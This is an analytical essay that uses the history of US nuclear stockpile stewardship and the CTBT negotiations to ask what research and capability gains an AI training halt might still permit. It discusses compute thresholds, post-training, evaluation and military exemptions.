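# Nuclear stockpile stewardship as a model for work permitted under an AI halt

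## Nuclear tests, moratoria and the question for AI

Stockpile stewardship is the programme that maintains and assesses nuclear warheads without explosive tests. The United States set it up in the 1990s, when the five established nuclear powers (the Soviet Union, Britain, the United States, France and China) stopped test explosions but kept their warheads and the laboratories that had designed them. Governments continued to pay those laboratories to study nuclear weapons, using computer simulation, experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and research facilities such as giant lasers.

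An AI halt, meaning an agreed or imposed stop on training AI systems beyond a stated limit, would probably also leave some work lawful, such as measuring what existing systems can do or making them safer. The weapons laboratories provide about three decades of evidence on what well-funded institutions achieve with the work a ban still permits. Writers on AI and arms control often draw on nuclear treaties but seldom on what the laboratories did afterwards, so most of the comparison between warheads and AI models is inference.

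### What a warhead contains and why states tested

A modern American nuclear weapon has about 6,000 parts, according to the National Academies' *Stockpile Stewardship Considerations*, part of a 2002 study of the test ban. Only some of them belong to the nuclear explosive package, which produces the nuclear explosion in two stages. In the primary, chemical explosives squeeze a plutonium core, called the pit, and its atoms split in a chain reaction. Energy from the primary sets off the secondary, which supplies most of the force of a modern weapon. Thousands of other parts arm the weapon, fire it at the right moment, guard against accidents and fit it to a missile or bomb. A ban on nuclear explosions restricts only tests of the package, so engineers may test everything else as often as they like.

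Yield is the energy an explosion releases, expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. A kiloton is a thousand tons of TNT. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2016), a briefing for American legislators, puts 150 kilotons at ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

Criticality is about whether a chain reaction sustains itself. When a nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. Physicists write *k* for the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. Below *k* = 1 the reaction dies away and the material is subcritical. At 1 it holds steady, and above 1 it grows. With *k* = 2, a single fission leads to 1,024 in the tenth generation. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT), published *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New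 U.S. Threats* in December 2025. In this white paper, Daryl Kimball reports that the main negotiating parties all read the treaty as forbidding any experiment with a self-sustaining chain reaction and permitting subcritical ones.

States tested warheads for four main purposes, and most American tests were done to prove new designs. Only a small fraction of the designs the laboratories tested were identical to a warhead that entered the stockpile. Yield, and yield for a given weight, increased rapidly for the first twenty years. The National Academies committee wrote that progress levelled off in the 1970s and early 1980s as the designs the armed services wanted approached physical limits.

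Checking the reliability of existing warheads required far fewer explosions. In its last decade of testing, the United States exploded one stockpile weapon a year. Nearly all of these were newly made, so the tests provided evidence about manufacturing but very little about ageing. There were also never enough tests to calculate a statistical failure rate. To estimate that rate, the laboratories depended on removing warheads from the stockpile and inspecting their parts, which no test ban prevents.

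Designers also used nuclear tests, together with calculations, to meet the American standard for one-point safety. Under this standard, if an accident sets off the chemical explosive at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million. Armed forces used nuclear tests to learn how blast and radiation affect missiles, satellites, ships and electronics, including their own.

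A test ban affects some of these purposes more than others. The committee judged that further tests would add little to confidence in the warheads the United States already had. It accepted that without tests the laboratories could no longer certify new designs, which means formally judging that they will work as required, with the same confidence. However, the Congressional Research Service quotes a 2007 warning from Condoleezza Rice, then Secretary of State, that the country might one day find a fault in a critical warhead that it could not diagnose or remedy without a test. The committee's historical evidence only partly addresses this concern, because all the failures it reviewed had appeared within three years of a warhead entering the stockpile, which gives limited guidance on very old warheads. For those, the committee relied on inspection and the replacement of worn parts, provided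 that the factories to make the parts existed.

### Who tested, and who stopped when

The Arms Control Association counts at least 2,056 nuclear tests by eight states, about half of them by the United States. It excludes the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and lists 24 joint British-American tests only under Britain.

| State | Tests | Last announced test |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 715 | October 1990 |
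| United Kingdom | 45 | November 1991 |
| United States | 1,030 | September 1992 |
| France | 210 | January 1996 |
| China | 45 | July 1996 |
| India | 3 | May 1998 |
| Pakistan | 2 | May 1998 |
| North Korea | 6 | September 2017 |

The Soviet Union stopped testing first, though accounts differ on when its moratorium began. The Congressional Research Service dates it from October 1990, the month of the last Soviet test. Kimball dates it from October 1991, when Moscow announced a one-year halt after a protest movement in Kazakhstan had pressed it to close the Semipalatinsk test site.

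The American moratorium on nuclear testing also ended British testing, because Britain had long used the American site in Nevada. Britain's last test took place there in November 1991, and the United States conducted its last on 23 September 1992. Days later, President George H. W. Bush reluctantly signed a spending law to which Congress had attached the moratorium. A joint British-American test named Icecap was nearly ready at the time but never took place.

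France declared a moratorium in April 1992, broke it in 1995 with a last series of tests, and stopped for good in January 1996. China tested until July of that year, less than two months before the treaty opened for signature. The five states stopped with very unequal test archives, the measurements a state keeps from its past explosions. The American archive came from more than a thousand tests and the Chinese one from 45.

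India and Pakistan each tested in May 1998 and then declared moratoria. North Korea is the only state to have announced a nuclear explosion this century. In January 2026, CNN reported that the time since North Korea's last test had become the longest period without a nuclear explosion since 1945 (Lendon, 2026, *Good news*).

### Where the treaty stands

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) opened for signature on 24 September 1996. Its first article commits each party not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". By July 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, according to the CTBTO (2026), the Vienna organisation building the treaty's monitoring system. Tonga was the latest to ratify it, as Persico reported in *Tonga ratifies nuclear test ban treaty amid China missile debacle* (2026).

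The treaty is still not in force, because Article XIV requires all 44 states on a list to ratify it first. The list covers the participants in the 1996 talks that had nuclear power or research reactors. Nine ratifications are missing, and any one of those nine states can block the treaty by doing nothing. They include the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel, which have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have not signed. The US Senate rejected ratification in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Kimball writes that doubts about the still unproven stewardship programme played a central part in the debate.

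Russia, the ninth, had ratified the treaty, but in October 2023 its lower house, the State Duma, voted unanimously to withdraw the ratification. In a statement reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the Duma complained that the United States had failed to ratify for 23 years. Russia did not withdraw its signature. In September 2026 its Foreign Ministry repeated that the step had restored a balance with Washington and that Russia still observed its testing moratorium, according to Interfax's *МИД отметил, что РФ продолжает соблюдать свой добровольный мораторий на ядерные испытания*.

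Signing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has some legal weight even without ratification. Under international law, a signatory must not defeat a treaty's object and purpose, and in September 2016 the five established nuclear powers declared that a nuclear test would do so. The National Academies committee noted that this obligation would bind the United States until a president formally announced that the country did not intend to ratify. The first Trump administration came close in 2018, when it declared that it would not seek the Senate's approval, but Kimball still treats the United States as bound. On-site inspections can take place only after the treaty enters into force, so disputes about very small explosions are hard to settle until then.

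For thirty years, the ban has depended on signatures, national moratoria and the expectation that one state's test would lead others to test. Only states that never signed the treaty have announced nuclear explosions since it opened for signature, but American threats since 2025 to resume testing have put the practice of not testing under strain.

### The activities that an AI halt would have to sort

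A large AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training run is a computation that sets or changes them. The computer gives the model a piece of data, measures how far the model's output is from the desired output, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. For the language models in common use, the total is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data thus needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Regulators like this measure because they can estimate it before anyone knows what the finished model will do. The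 European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a halt could set its limit in the same units. Unlike criticality, such a limit would not mark a physical threshold, and better methods can produce a stronger model from the same number of operations.

Much of what developers do lies outside the first large training run. In post-training, they train the model further, for example by rewarding successful attempts at programming tasks, which can take far less computation than the first run. Evaluation means measuring what a system can do or how it behaves. To find the most a model can do, evaluators must use elicitation, which means trying better prompts, giving the model tools and more computing time, or training it lightly for the task. Engineers also write scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools, memory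 and a way of working through long assignments. Safety work covers research and training meant to make AI systems reliable, controllable or harder to misuse. A limit on the size of training runs would not restrict evaluation or scaffolds, and it would cover post-training and safety training only if the rules counted that computation too.

Governments might also exempt their armed forces entirely. A defence ministry has reason to keep foreign inspectors out of classified computing centres, and a government that suspects a rival of cheating will want a hedge. The AI Act does not apply to systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The CTBT offers no precedent for such an exemption. It binds the weapons laboratories above all, and stewardship is lawful because the treaty permits the activity, regardless of who carries it out. An AI halt could exempt both certain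 activities and certain institutions.

### Four meanings of "advance"

The same question applies to both fields: if a ban stops one activity but permits related ones, who still gains capability, how much, and by what route? The answer depends on what counts as an advance, which can mean at least four things.

The American stewardship programme put new emphasis on understanding how warheads perform and how their materials age, and a laboratory can learn a great deal about both without altering a weapon. Knowledge is also held by people, and the National Academies committee thought that the lack of new weapons to develop harmed recruitment more than the lack of tests did. Under an AI halt, researchers could similarly learn from small models which training methods work, and save what they learned for use after the halt.

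Passing its annual assessment does not make a warhead more powerful, but it gives the owner better grounds to rely on it. The gain in confidence might be larger for AI, because commanders have long trusted their warheads, whereas doubts about how an AI system will behave are a reason not to use it. Evaluation could remove some of those doubts.

The test ban most plainly obstructs new designs. Kimball quotes a 2012 National Academy of Sciences study, which found that even experienced nuclear powers were unlikely to deploy new types of strategic weapon outside the range of their past tests without conducting several multi-kiloton test explosions. States with few or no tests face a higher barrier, since they cannot readily validate the steps from a simple fission bomb to a compact two-stage weapon. The ban therefore leaves the most freedom to the states with the largest archives of test data.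 However, people can disagree about which designs count as new. The 2002 committee accepted that a nuclear package of proven design could go into an entirely new delivery system, provided there were limits on how much the new surroundings affected it. An old AI model that had undergone heavy post-training would be similarly hard to classify as old or new.

Finally, military effect, meaning what armed forces can do in war, can grow while the nuclear package stays the same. A more accurate missile makes an old warhead more dangerous to a hardened target, and so does a better fuze, one of the many parts that engineers may test freely. Having more warheads also increases military effect, and the committee found that if the United States wanted more of a proven design, the obstacle would be its capacity to manufacture pits, not the absence of tests. Under an AI halt, an armed force could likewise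 run more copies of a model it already had, and connect them to its sensors and weapons, without another training run.

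## The bargain behind the test ban

Bargaining between 1992 and 1996 settled what weapons laboratories may do under the test ban. In Washington, politicians who wanted to end testing had to reach an agreement with the armed forces and the laboratories. In Geneva, the five nuclear powers had to agree with one another and with states that had no nuclear weapons on which experiments would stay lawful.

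### Fifteen tests that never took place

The American moratorium began as a plan to allow a limited number of tests. On 3 August 1992, Senator Mark Hatfield and four colleagues proposed an amendment to the bill that funded nuclear testing. Its text, printed in the Congressional Record, banned all tests before July 1993. The government could then hold up to 15 tests before a final cut-off on 30 September 1996. With few exceptions, it could test only warheads fitted with a modern safety feature, such as a chemical explosive that is very hard to set off by accident. The president could also approve one reliability test and one British test in each reporting period.

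The amendment favoured safety tests because supporters of testing had made safety their main argument. Senator Johnston of Louisiana told the Senate that all but one of the four or five tests planned for that year concerned safety, and that most American warheads lacked the best available safety features. He also put on record official summaries of 32 accidents involving nuclear weapons. None had produced even a partial nuclear explosion, but two had scattered nuclear material widely. Opponents suspected that safety was a new justification for continuing the same programme. The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, complained in *Nuclear Weapons Testing Moratorium* (1992), its guide to a vote in Congress, that the main justification for testing had "abruptly shifted" from staying ahead in the arms competition to improving safety.

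Both houses passed the measure in September. President Bush opposed a test ban, but the same bill contained money for Texas and other states that mattered to him in the coming election, according to Rebecca Johnson's history of the negotiations, *Unfinished Business* (2009). Johnson had campaigned for a test ban before she reported on the talks from Geneva. Bush signed the bill on 2 October 1992. *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz on the 30th Anniversary* (2022) treats the signing as the foundation of the later treaty.

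President Clinton therefore had to decide in 1993 whether to use the 15 tests. Most officials from the weapons laboratories wanted them, and the Secretaries of Defense and State argued that Congress had agreed to them as part of a deal. The Energy Secretary, Hazel O'Leary, whose department ran the laboratories, asked for time to hear both sides and concluded that the stockpile did not need further tests. The law's conditions helped her case because, as Johnson explains, the government could hold a safety or reliability test only if it planned to install the resulting improvement in its arsenal. Each test would have committed it to paying for changes to warheads and revising how the armed forces handled them. Campaigners also organised thousands of letters and published a poll in which 72% of Americans favoured continuing the moratorium. Clinton extended the moratorium on 3 July, and the United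 States held none of the 15 tests.

The condition attached to the tests may have mattered as much as their number, because it made safety testing expensive for anyone who did not intend to make weapons safer. An AI halt could apply a similar condition, allowing extra training for safety only to developers who commit to using the resulting safeguard. No government has tried such a rule, and a developer could promise to use a safeguard more easily than an air force can refit its bombs.

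Under the final law, the cut-off would apply "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*. This exception is still in force, and the U.S. Code's *Testing of nuclear weapons* adds that a foreign test after September 1996 lifts the prohibition. On a plain reading, India's tests of May 1998 lifted it. Since then, presidential policy and the U.S. signature of the treaty, rather than the 1992 law, have restrained the United States.

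### How small an explosion to allow

Treaty negotiations opened in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament, a body of 38 states in Geneva that took decisions by consensus. The five nuclear powers also met privately to agree on what they called "activities not prohibited". Much of their argument concerned hydronuclear experiments, which go slightly past criticality and release a very small nuclear yield. Each government wanted to protect the work it thought its own arsenal needed, and the limits they had in mind were far apart. Johnson gives these figures for the early part of the talks, drawn from accounts of the private meetings:

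| State | Largest explosion it wanted to allow (TNT equivalent) |
|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 kilograms |
| United Kingdom | about 45 kilograms |
| Russia | 10 tons |
| France | 100 to 300 tons |
| China | officially none; perhaps 500 tons if the others insisted on a limit |

The largest of these figures is more than 250,000 times the smallest. The American limit was four pounds of TNT, the same amount used in the standard for one-point safety. American officials described it as a margin for error in a ban on all yields. France's figure was much higher, partly because France had not finished preparing to simulate weapons by computer. China publicly opposed any threshold but wanted an exemption for explosions with a civil purpose.

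Britain and France also asked for the right to hold an occasional full test of a weapon's safety in "exceptional circumstances". France suggested one every five or ten years. The United States, Russia and China objected because nobody could verify that a state was not using a safety test to improve a design. India and Pakistan argued that a government with doubts about a weapon's safety should eliminate the weapon. Britain and France dropped the proposal in April 1995.

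A month later, the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) made that treaty permanent. It commits nearly all states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them. In return for making it permanent, these states obtained a promise that negotiators would finish the test ban by the end of 1996 and that the nuclear powers would show "utmost restraint" in the meantime. China exploded a nuclear device within days, and in June France announced a last series of tests. The non-nuclear states felt cheated. Johnson thinks that in 1994 many of them would have accepted hydronuclear experiments to secure a treaty, but by the summer of 1995 they would accept no threshold below which explosions were allowed.

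In Washington, the Pentagon was asking for a limit of 500 tons. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine, physicists at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that explosions well below that size would let designers partly check new weapons but do little for the safety of old ones. O'Leary had commissioned a report from JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. It became public on 4 August 1995, during a Senate debate on hydronuclear experiments. According to Johnson, JASON concluded that explosions below a kiloton would be only marginally useful for keeping the stockpile safe.

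That finding weakened the technical case for any threshold, since the disputed experiments offered the armed forces little they needed. The laboratories were also less united than in 1993. Some of their scientists still wanted to test, but others had a stake in the new stewardship programme's well-funded projects.

### Zero yield and the safeguards

France told the Conference on 10 August 1995 that it would accept a complete ban. The next day, in the White House's *Statement by the President* (1995), Clinton announced that he would negotiate "a true zero yield comprehensive test ban". A zero-yield ban prohibits hydronuclear experiments, which sustain a chain reaction, but not subcritical ones. The Independent reported that Clinton had overruled his Pentagon advisers, who wanted to allow tests with yields of up to 500 tons.

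Clinton attached six safeguards to the decision, as conditions for American entry into the treaty. Péczeli and Goodwin (2020), in *Technical Issues in the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Ratification Debate*, list them as follows:

- a stockpile stewardship programme with a broad range of experiments;
- modern nuclear laboratories and research programmes;
- the basic capability to resume test explosions;
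- research to improve monitoring of the treaty;
- better intelligence about nuclear arsenals around the world;
- readiness to withdraw if the government could no longer certify its weapons with high confidence.

In *Statement on Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban Negotiations*, Clinton (1995) called a safe and reliable stockpile "a supreme national interest". The phrase had legal significance because arms control treaties commonly let a state withdraw when its supreme interests are in danger. Clinton said he would be prepared to leave the treaty and test if the Secretaries of Defense and Energy reported that they could no longer certify a critical type of warhead. The directors of the weapons laboratories, among others, would advise the Secretaries. Clinton also admitted that existing monitoring would not reliably detect very small tests.

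This arrangement gave the laboratories unusual influence because they received most of the benefits of the bargain and also helped judge whether it was working. A director who thought the budget too small could say that confidence was falling, and a president would find that hard to ignore. The laboratories and the Pentagon had obtained similar safeguards from President Kennedy when he agreed to the 1963 treaty that drove testing underground. On the day of Clinton's announcement, O'Leary (1995) promised in *Statement from Secretary Hazel R. O'Leary on President Clinton's Announcement* that stewardship would sustain a strong base of "capable scientists, engineers, and facilities".

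The other powers knew about these conditions before they signed. The United States sent Clinton's statement and the safeguards to the Conference on 17 August. In September, Britain accepted zero yield and stated similar conditions for maintaining its stockpile and its ability to design weapons. Russia resented the zero-yield decision and formally accepted it only in May 1996. Its own list of conditions closely followed the American one and included the right to withdraw and test if it lost confidence in a key type of weapon. China also accepted zero yield in 1996.

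The safeguards were expensive. At a Senate hearing in 1997, the Clinton administration confirmed that it would spend about $4.5 billion on stewardship in the 1999 fiscal year and use that sum as the baseline for later budgets. A former director of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told Péczeli and Goodwin that the total over two decades would be tens of billions of dollars. Twenty years at the 1999 rate would cost $90 billion before inflation. The money paid for several very large experimental facilities and computers that had to be more than a million times faster than those of 1995. The treaty did not oblige Congress to provide this money, so Clinton asked for support from both parties "over the next decade and beyond".

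### What Article I leaves lawful

The State Department explained the American understanding of the treaty's main prohibition in a commentary on *Article I*. On its reading, a state must not carry out a nuclear explosion, but it may do other things that release nuclear energy. The department's examples of lawful work include:

- computer modelling;
- experiments with reactors that produce short bursts of radiation;
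- experiments with machines that release stored electricity in intense pulses;
- laser fusion, in which lasers heat and compress tiny pellets of fuel;
- research on the properties of plutonium, uranium and chemical explosives;
- experiments that use explosives to study how weapon materials behave under pressure, including subcritical ones.

The department added that these were only illustrations, and it also listed activities much closer to making weapons. As long as no nuclear explosion takes place, the United States understands the treaty to allow the "design, development, production, and remanufacture of nuclear weapons", as well as flight tests, replacement parts and changes to weapons. The department described these as activities required to keep the stockpile safe, secure and reliable, but Article I does not restrict work according to its purpose. The same rule that lets a laboratory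 replace a worn part also lets it design a more destructive warhead, though the difficulty of certifying the result holds it back.

A precise definition of "nuclear explosion" might have narrowed this freedom, but the negotiators deliberately left one out. The State Department wrote that the United States had decided at the outset that a definition was unnecessary and would probably cause problems. Johnson gives a further reason, which is that at the start of the talks the United States, Russia, Britain and France all wanted enough ambiguity to continue very small explosions. China argued for exact wording because it feared that more technically advanced states would exploit any loophole.

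Defining the term would also have forced negotiators to decide what laboratory work to allow. In June 1995, India proposed banning any release of nuclear energy caused by compressing nuclear material, with chemical explosives or by other means. Johnson notes that this would have prohibited laser fusion, whose legality some critics still dispute. After the zero-yield decision, negotiators kept a short text proposed by Australia and relied on the nuclear powers' public statements for its meaning. This made agreement easier in 1996, but it left no agreed definition for settling later accusations of very small tests.

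Germany and Sweden proposed that the treaty also ban preparations for a nuclear explosion, so that inspectors could act before one took place. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and Australia objected that preparations would be hard to define, hard to tell apart from lawful work and costly to monitor. Those objections had some force, since a test site can also host subcritical experiments. The State Department also acknowledged that a ban on preparations might interfere with the American ability to resume testing, which was one of Clinton's safeguards.

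Iran proposed closing the test sites, but the United States refused, arguing that the sites were also research laboratories. Indonesia wanted to prohibit tests by computer simulation, but withdrew its proposal in early 1996. The negotiators considered a much broader ban that would have covered preparation, facilities and simulation, but chose to prohibit only nuclear explosions.

### Why peaceful explosions are banned too

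The nuclear powers won their case for laboratory work, but China failed to secure an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions, which are blasts for civil purposes such as mining. China argued that a populous developing country with few resources per head could not give up a potentially useful technology forever. The Soviet Union and the United States had both tried such explosions and abandoned them, partly for environmental reasons and partly because they brought little economic benefit.

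The main objection to civil nuclear explosions, though, was military, because the device is essentially the same as a bomb and the state that sets it off learns much the same things as it would from a weapons test. The State Department's commentary traces this reasoning to the 1963 treaty, whose negotiators added the words "or any other nuclear explosion" to prevent anyone from obtaining military data from a supposedly peaceful blast. When China suggested reserving civil explosions for the five nuclear powers, India proposed adding any state that had already conducted one. That would have included India, which had called its own 1974 explosion peaceful.

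In early 1996 several delegations were ready to compromise. Iran suggested allowing a civil explosion if four-fifths of the treaty's members approved it and inspectors confirmed its peaceful purpose. The proposal looked harmless at first because such a majority seemed unlikely. Campaigners then pointed out that a state would have to do research before making a request, so it could keep weapon designers at work for years on a device that was supposed to have no military value. They warned that the clause might become "a life-saver for the nuclear weapon laboratories", and it lost support.

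Canada and China eventually worked out a compromise that let China give way. If any member of the treaty asks, a conference of members may consider permitting peaceful nuclear explosions, but it can recommend the change only by consensus, and the amendment itself also needs consensus. Until the treaty is amended, all nuclear explosions are illegal, including peaceful ones.

The negotiators banned both safety tests and peaceful explosions because a nuclear explosion would yield military knowledge whatever its declared purpose. An AI halt that followed this precedent would prohibit every training run above its limit, including those that developers describe as safety work. The precedent gives less support for restricting work below the limit, because the test ban left the laboratories almost entirely free to do work that stopped short of a nuclear explosion.

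### India's objection

In the treaty's preamble, the parties recognise that ending nuclear explosions restricts the development and qualitative improvement of nuclear weapons. No article forbids a state to improve its weapons by other means, so the ban on explosions is the treaty's only binding means of pursuing this aim.

India objected to this gap in October 1995, when Atal Behari Vajpayee, a member of parliament who soon became prime minister, told a United Nations committee that "developing new warheads or refining existing ones" with innovative technology would violate the spirit of the treaty. A few weeks later, the US Department of Energy announced that it would begin subcritical experiments in Nevada in June 1996. Egypt, Pakistan and Sri Lanka criticised the plan in Geneva. John Holum, director of the US arms control agency, replied that the treaty would still prevent the nuclear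 powers from pursuing new or advanced nuclear weapon technologies.

In January 1996 India proposed a ten-year timetable for nuclear disarmament and explicit language against qualitative improvements to nuclear weapons. It wanted to make the timetable a condition for the treaty's entry into force, which the nuclear powers were unlikely to accept. India then refused to join and blocked consensus on the final text in Geneva, so supporters took the treaty to the UN General Assembly.

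Many diplomats doubted India's sincerity. American intelligence had reported apparent preparations for a test in Rajasthan in late 1995, and Johnson believes that India was creating grounds for staying out of the treaty. The ban India proposed in June 1995 would have allowed peaceful nuclear explosions, and its tests in 1998 strengthened these suspicions. But India's objection could be sound even if its motives were self-interested, and the State Department's own list of lawful activities shows that India had described the treaty accurately.

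### The price of consent or the defeat of the purpose

There is good evidence that permitting some work helped win consent to the ban. Clinton made his support conditional on it, and Britain and Russia copied his conditions. Johnson, who criticises the laboratories throughout her history, calls Clinton's decision a trade-off and thinks he had to make it to save the negotiations. Zero yield also gave each side what it cared about most. The non-nuclear states got a ban with no exceptions for small explosions, and the laboratories kept their staff, their budgets and a way to resume testing.

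It is harder to show that the programme had to cost so much. JASON's advice and the public campaign also pushed Clinton toward the test ban, as the safeguards did, and nobody can say whether a cheaper programme would have satisfied the Pentagon. Besides securing consent, the money gave the laboratories facilities and knowledge that they could use for any lawful work on weapons.

Whether this work defeated the treaty's purpose depends on what the purpose was. Péczeli and Goodwin describe three views that were already competing in the late 1970s. The first was that a ban would lead to disarmament because states could not maintain weapons without testing them. Stewardship defeats that purpose because it is designed to maintain weapons without testing. The second was that a ban would limit the arms race while preserving deterrence, and a programme that maintains old warheads serves that purpose.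 The third was that a ban should stop both the spread of nuclear weapons and their improvement by states that already had them. On this view, the answer depends on how much the laboratories have managed to improve weapons without explosions.

Opponents in the US Senate had the opposite fear to India's, that the permitted work would achieve too little. The Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?*, a conservative critique of the 1995 decision, argued that nobody could maintain a reliable stockpile without tests and that Clinton had in effect chosen unilateral disarmament. At the 1997 hearing, Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos, conceded that confidence in the stockpile had "decreased somewhat" since testing stopped, but thought stewardship was the best way to keep it high. Robert Barker, an assistant to the director of Livermore, said the programme would never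 provide new designs or as much confidence as testing had.

When the Senate voted in October 1999, most of the large facilities were years from completion, so senators had to judge the program by what it was expected to do. Defense Secretary William Cohen testified in favour of the treaty and pointed to advances in simulation, in remarks published by the State Department's International Information Programs office. The treaty fell 19 votes short of the 67 it needed.

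The safeguards therefore failed to win the Senate's consent, although they had helped to win the government's. The United States still kept to the bargain by funding stewardship and not testing. In July 2019 the agency that runs the weapons laboratories reported that the government had certified the stockpile for the 23rd year in a row. That record is evidence against the prediction that the arsenal would decay, but it comes from the institutions whose budgets depended on the programme's success. Péczeli and Goodwin, who regard stewardship as a success, also work at Livermore, where Goodwin once led the weapons programme.

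## Simulating weapons by computer

The directors of the American weapons laboratories rely on computer simulation, laboratory experiments and measurements from old tests when they report each year that the warheads still work. Many of the machines they use did not exist when testing stopped. *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016) describes how a small team planned these machines in the early 1990s. Victor Reis, then a senior official in the Department of Energy, chaired the team, whose members came from the department and the three laboratories. Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear explosive package, and Sandia engineers the rest of the weapon. The team expected the stewardship programme to cost about as much as the testing programme had.

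### How calculation took over from explosions

Designers depended on calculation long before they stopped testing, because an explosion gave them little information about the inside of a warhead. George Miller designed warheads at Livermore in the 1970s and later directed the laboratory. He explains in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* (2025) that instruments outside the device let designers infer its yield and a few other overall results, but rarely why it had behaved as it did. Designers built a device from their best calculations, exploded it and revised the design, an old approach that Péczeli and Goodwin call "cut and try".

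The calculations also depended on test explosions. Early computers were too slow to represent a weapon in three dimensions, so designers treated it as perfectly symmetrical. To make up for this and for gaps in the physics, they adjusted numbers in the program until its output matched a particular test, a procedure called calibration. They could then use the program to study small changes to the tested design. Miller recalls that different tests within the same family of designs often needed different calibrations, a sign that the adjustments were compensating for something the designers did not understand.

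At a 2015 conference, Ernest Moniz, then Energy Secretary, described the replacement for this approach (*Program to characterize US nuclear stockpile declared a success*, Physics Today, 2015). The laboratories would divide the explosion into its main physical processes and measure each one in experiments. They would use those measurements to check a computer model of each process, then join the models into a simulation of the whole explosion and compare it with the results of past tests.

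A National Academies review of the laboratories' science from the early 2010s found that a typical Livermore program for simulating the whole explosion had 750,000 to a million lines of code, plus about three million lines in shared libraries. Such a program divides an object into small cells, calculates how the contents of each cell change over a very short interval, and repeats the calculation for the next interval. In an unclassified example from the review, a Livermore program called KULL simulated 12 nanoseconds of an astrophysics experiment on how X-rays pass through matter like that in a star's atmosphere. The calculation had more than 275 million unknowns and took 30,000 steps.

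Each kind of experiment checks only part of the simulation. At Los Alamos, a machine called DARHT takes X-ray pictures as chemical explosives compress a full-size mock primary that contains a substitute for plutonium. Scientists use large lasers and electrical machines to study matter and radiation at very high temperatures and pressures. They collect data on plutonium itself in underground experiments in Nevada.

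Some of this work has settled practical questions about old warheads. Radioactive decay slowly fills plutonium with helium, and many experts expected the helium bubbles to merge into holes that would weaken the metal. Scientists studied old plutonium from the stockpile and made samples that aged faster by adding a faster-decaying form of plutonium. According to Reis and colleagues, the expected holes have not appeared, and in 2006 the laboratories estimated that most pits would last 85 years or more. As late as 2016, however, the laboratories lacked complete data on how aged plutonium behaves when explosives compress it.

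Designers check the whole simulation by running it for past tests whose results they know. Miller reports that a modern program can match the past tests of a broad category of warheads at once, often without much recalibration. This is better evidence than matching each test separately, because designers have fewer numbers to adjust. Tests that failed or gave strange results are especially useful, since a program with the right physics should reproduce those too. Many of the old anomalies now have explanations, but Miller concedes that no single approach to simulation can yet describe the entire test archive. Even with more computing, a match is weaker evidence than a correct prediction of a new explosion would be, because the designers who choose the models know how the old tests came out.

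### The yearly assessment

Designers also need to know what condition the real warheads are in. In 2002, the National Academies committee described how the laboratories took 21 or 22 warheads of each type from the stockpile at random every two years and dismantled them. They aimed for a 90% chance of finding any flaw that affected at least a tenth of that type. If a tenth of a large group has a flaw, each warhead chosen at random has a 90% chance of being sound. The chance that all 22 are sound, and that inspectors therefore miss the flaw, is 0.9²², or just under 10%.

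Every year, the teams responsible for each warhead present the results of these inspections, and of experiments and simulations, to the directors of their laboratories. Miller describes several layers of review. The directors also hear from a team at the other design laboratory and from an internal "red team" that looks for mistakes. A separate panel of experts advises the commander of US Strategic Command, who is responsible for the country's nuclear forces. The three directors and the commander then report independently to the president, through the Secretaries of Energy and Defense, and must say whether they need a nuclear test.

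Miller calls these reports expert judgements rather than proofs, and says the same was true when the country still conducted nuclear tests. Rivalry between Los Alamos and Livermore gives reviewers some reason to look for errors. But all the reviewers use the same data, most of it secret, and many have spent their careers in the same few institutions. If the whole community shared a mistaken assumption, the reviews might not reveal it.

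### From one teraflop to El Capitan

The planners of stewardship thought computing would be one of the hardest parts. In 1993 they estimated that they would need 100 teraflops (100 trillion floating-point operations per second) within ten years. They put this at 10,000 times the speed of the fastest computers then available and a million times the speed of the ones weapon designers normally used.

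The planners had a deadline because warheads were ageing and the last experts who had worked on nuclear tests would soon retire. Computer speed usually doubled every 18 months, which would have made computers only about 100 times faster in ten years. The programme needed speed to double about every nine months, so the Department of Energy started the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative, now called the Advanced Simulation and Computing programme. It paid manufacturers to develop machines in which thousands of processors worked on one problem at the same time, and the three laboratories took turns buying each new, larger machine.

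In December 1996, Sandia's ASCI Red became the first computer to reach a teraflop. Roadrunner, at Los Alamos, reached a petaflop in 2008. By 2016, Reis and colleagues write, Livermore's Sequoia was running at 17 petaflops, 170 times the original goal, with more than 1.5 million processor cores. Livermore's El Capitan became the world's fastest computer in November 2024, at about 1.7 exaflops, roughly 1.7 million times as fast as ASCI Red.

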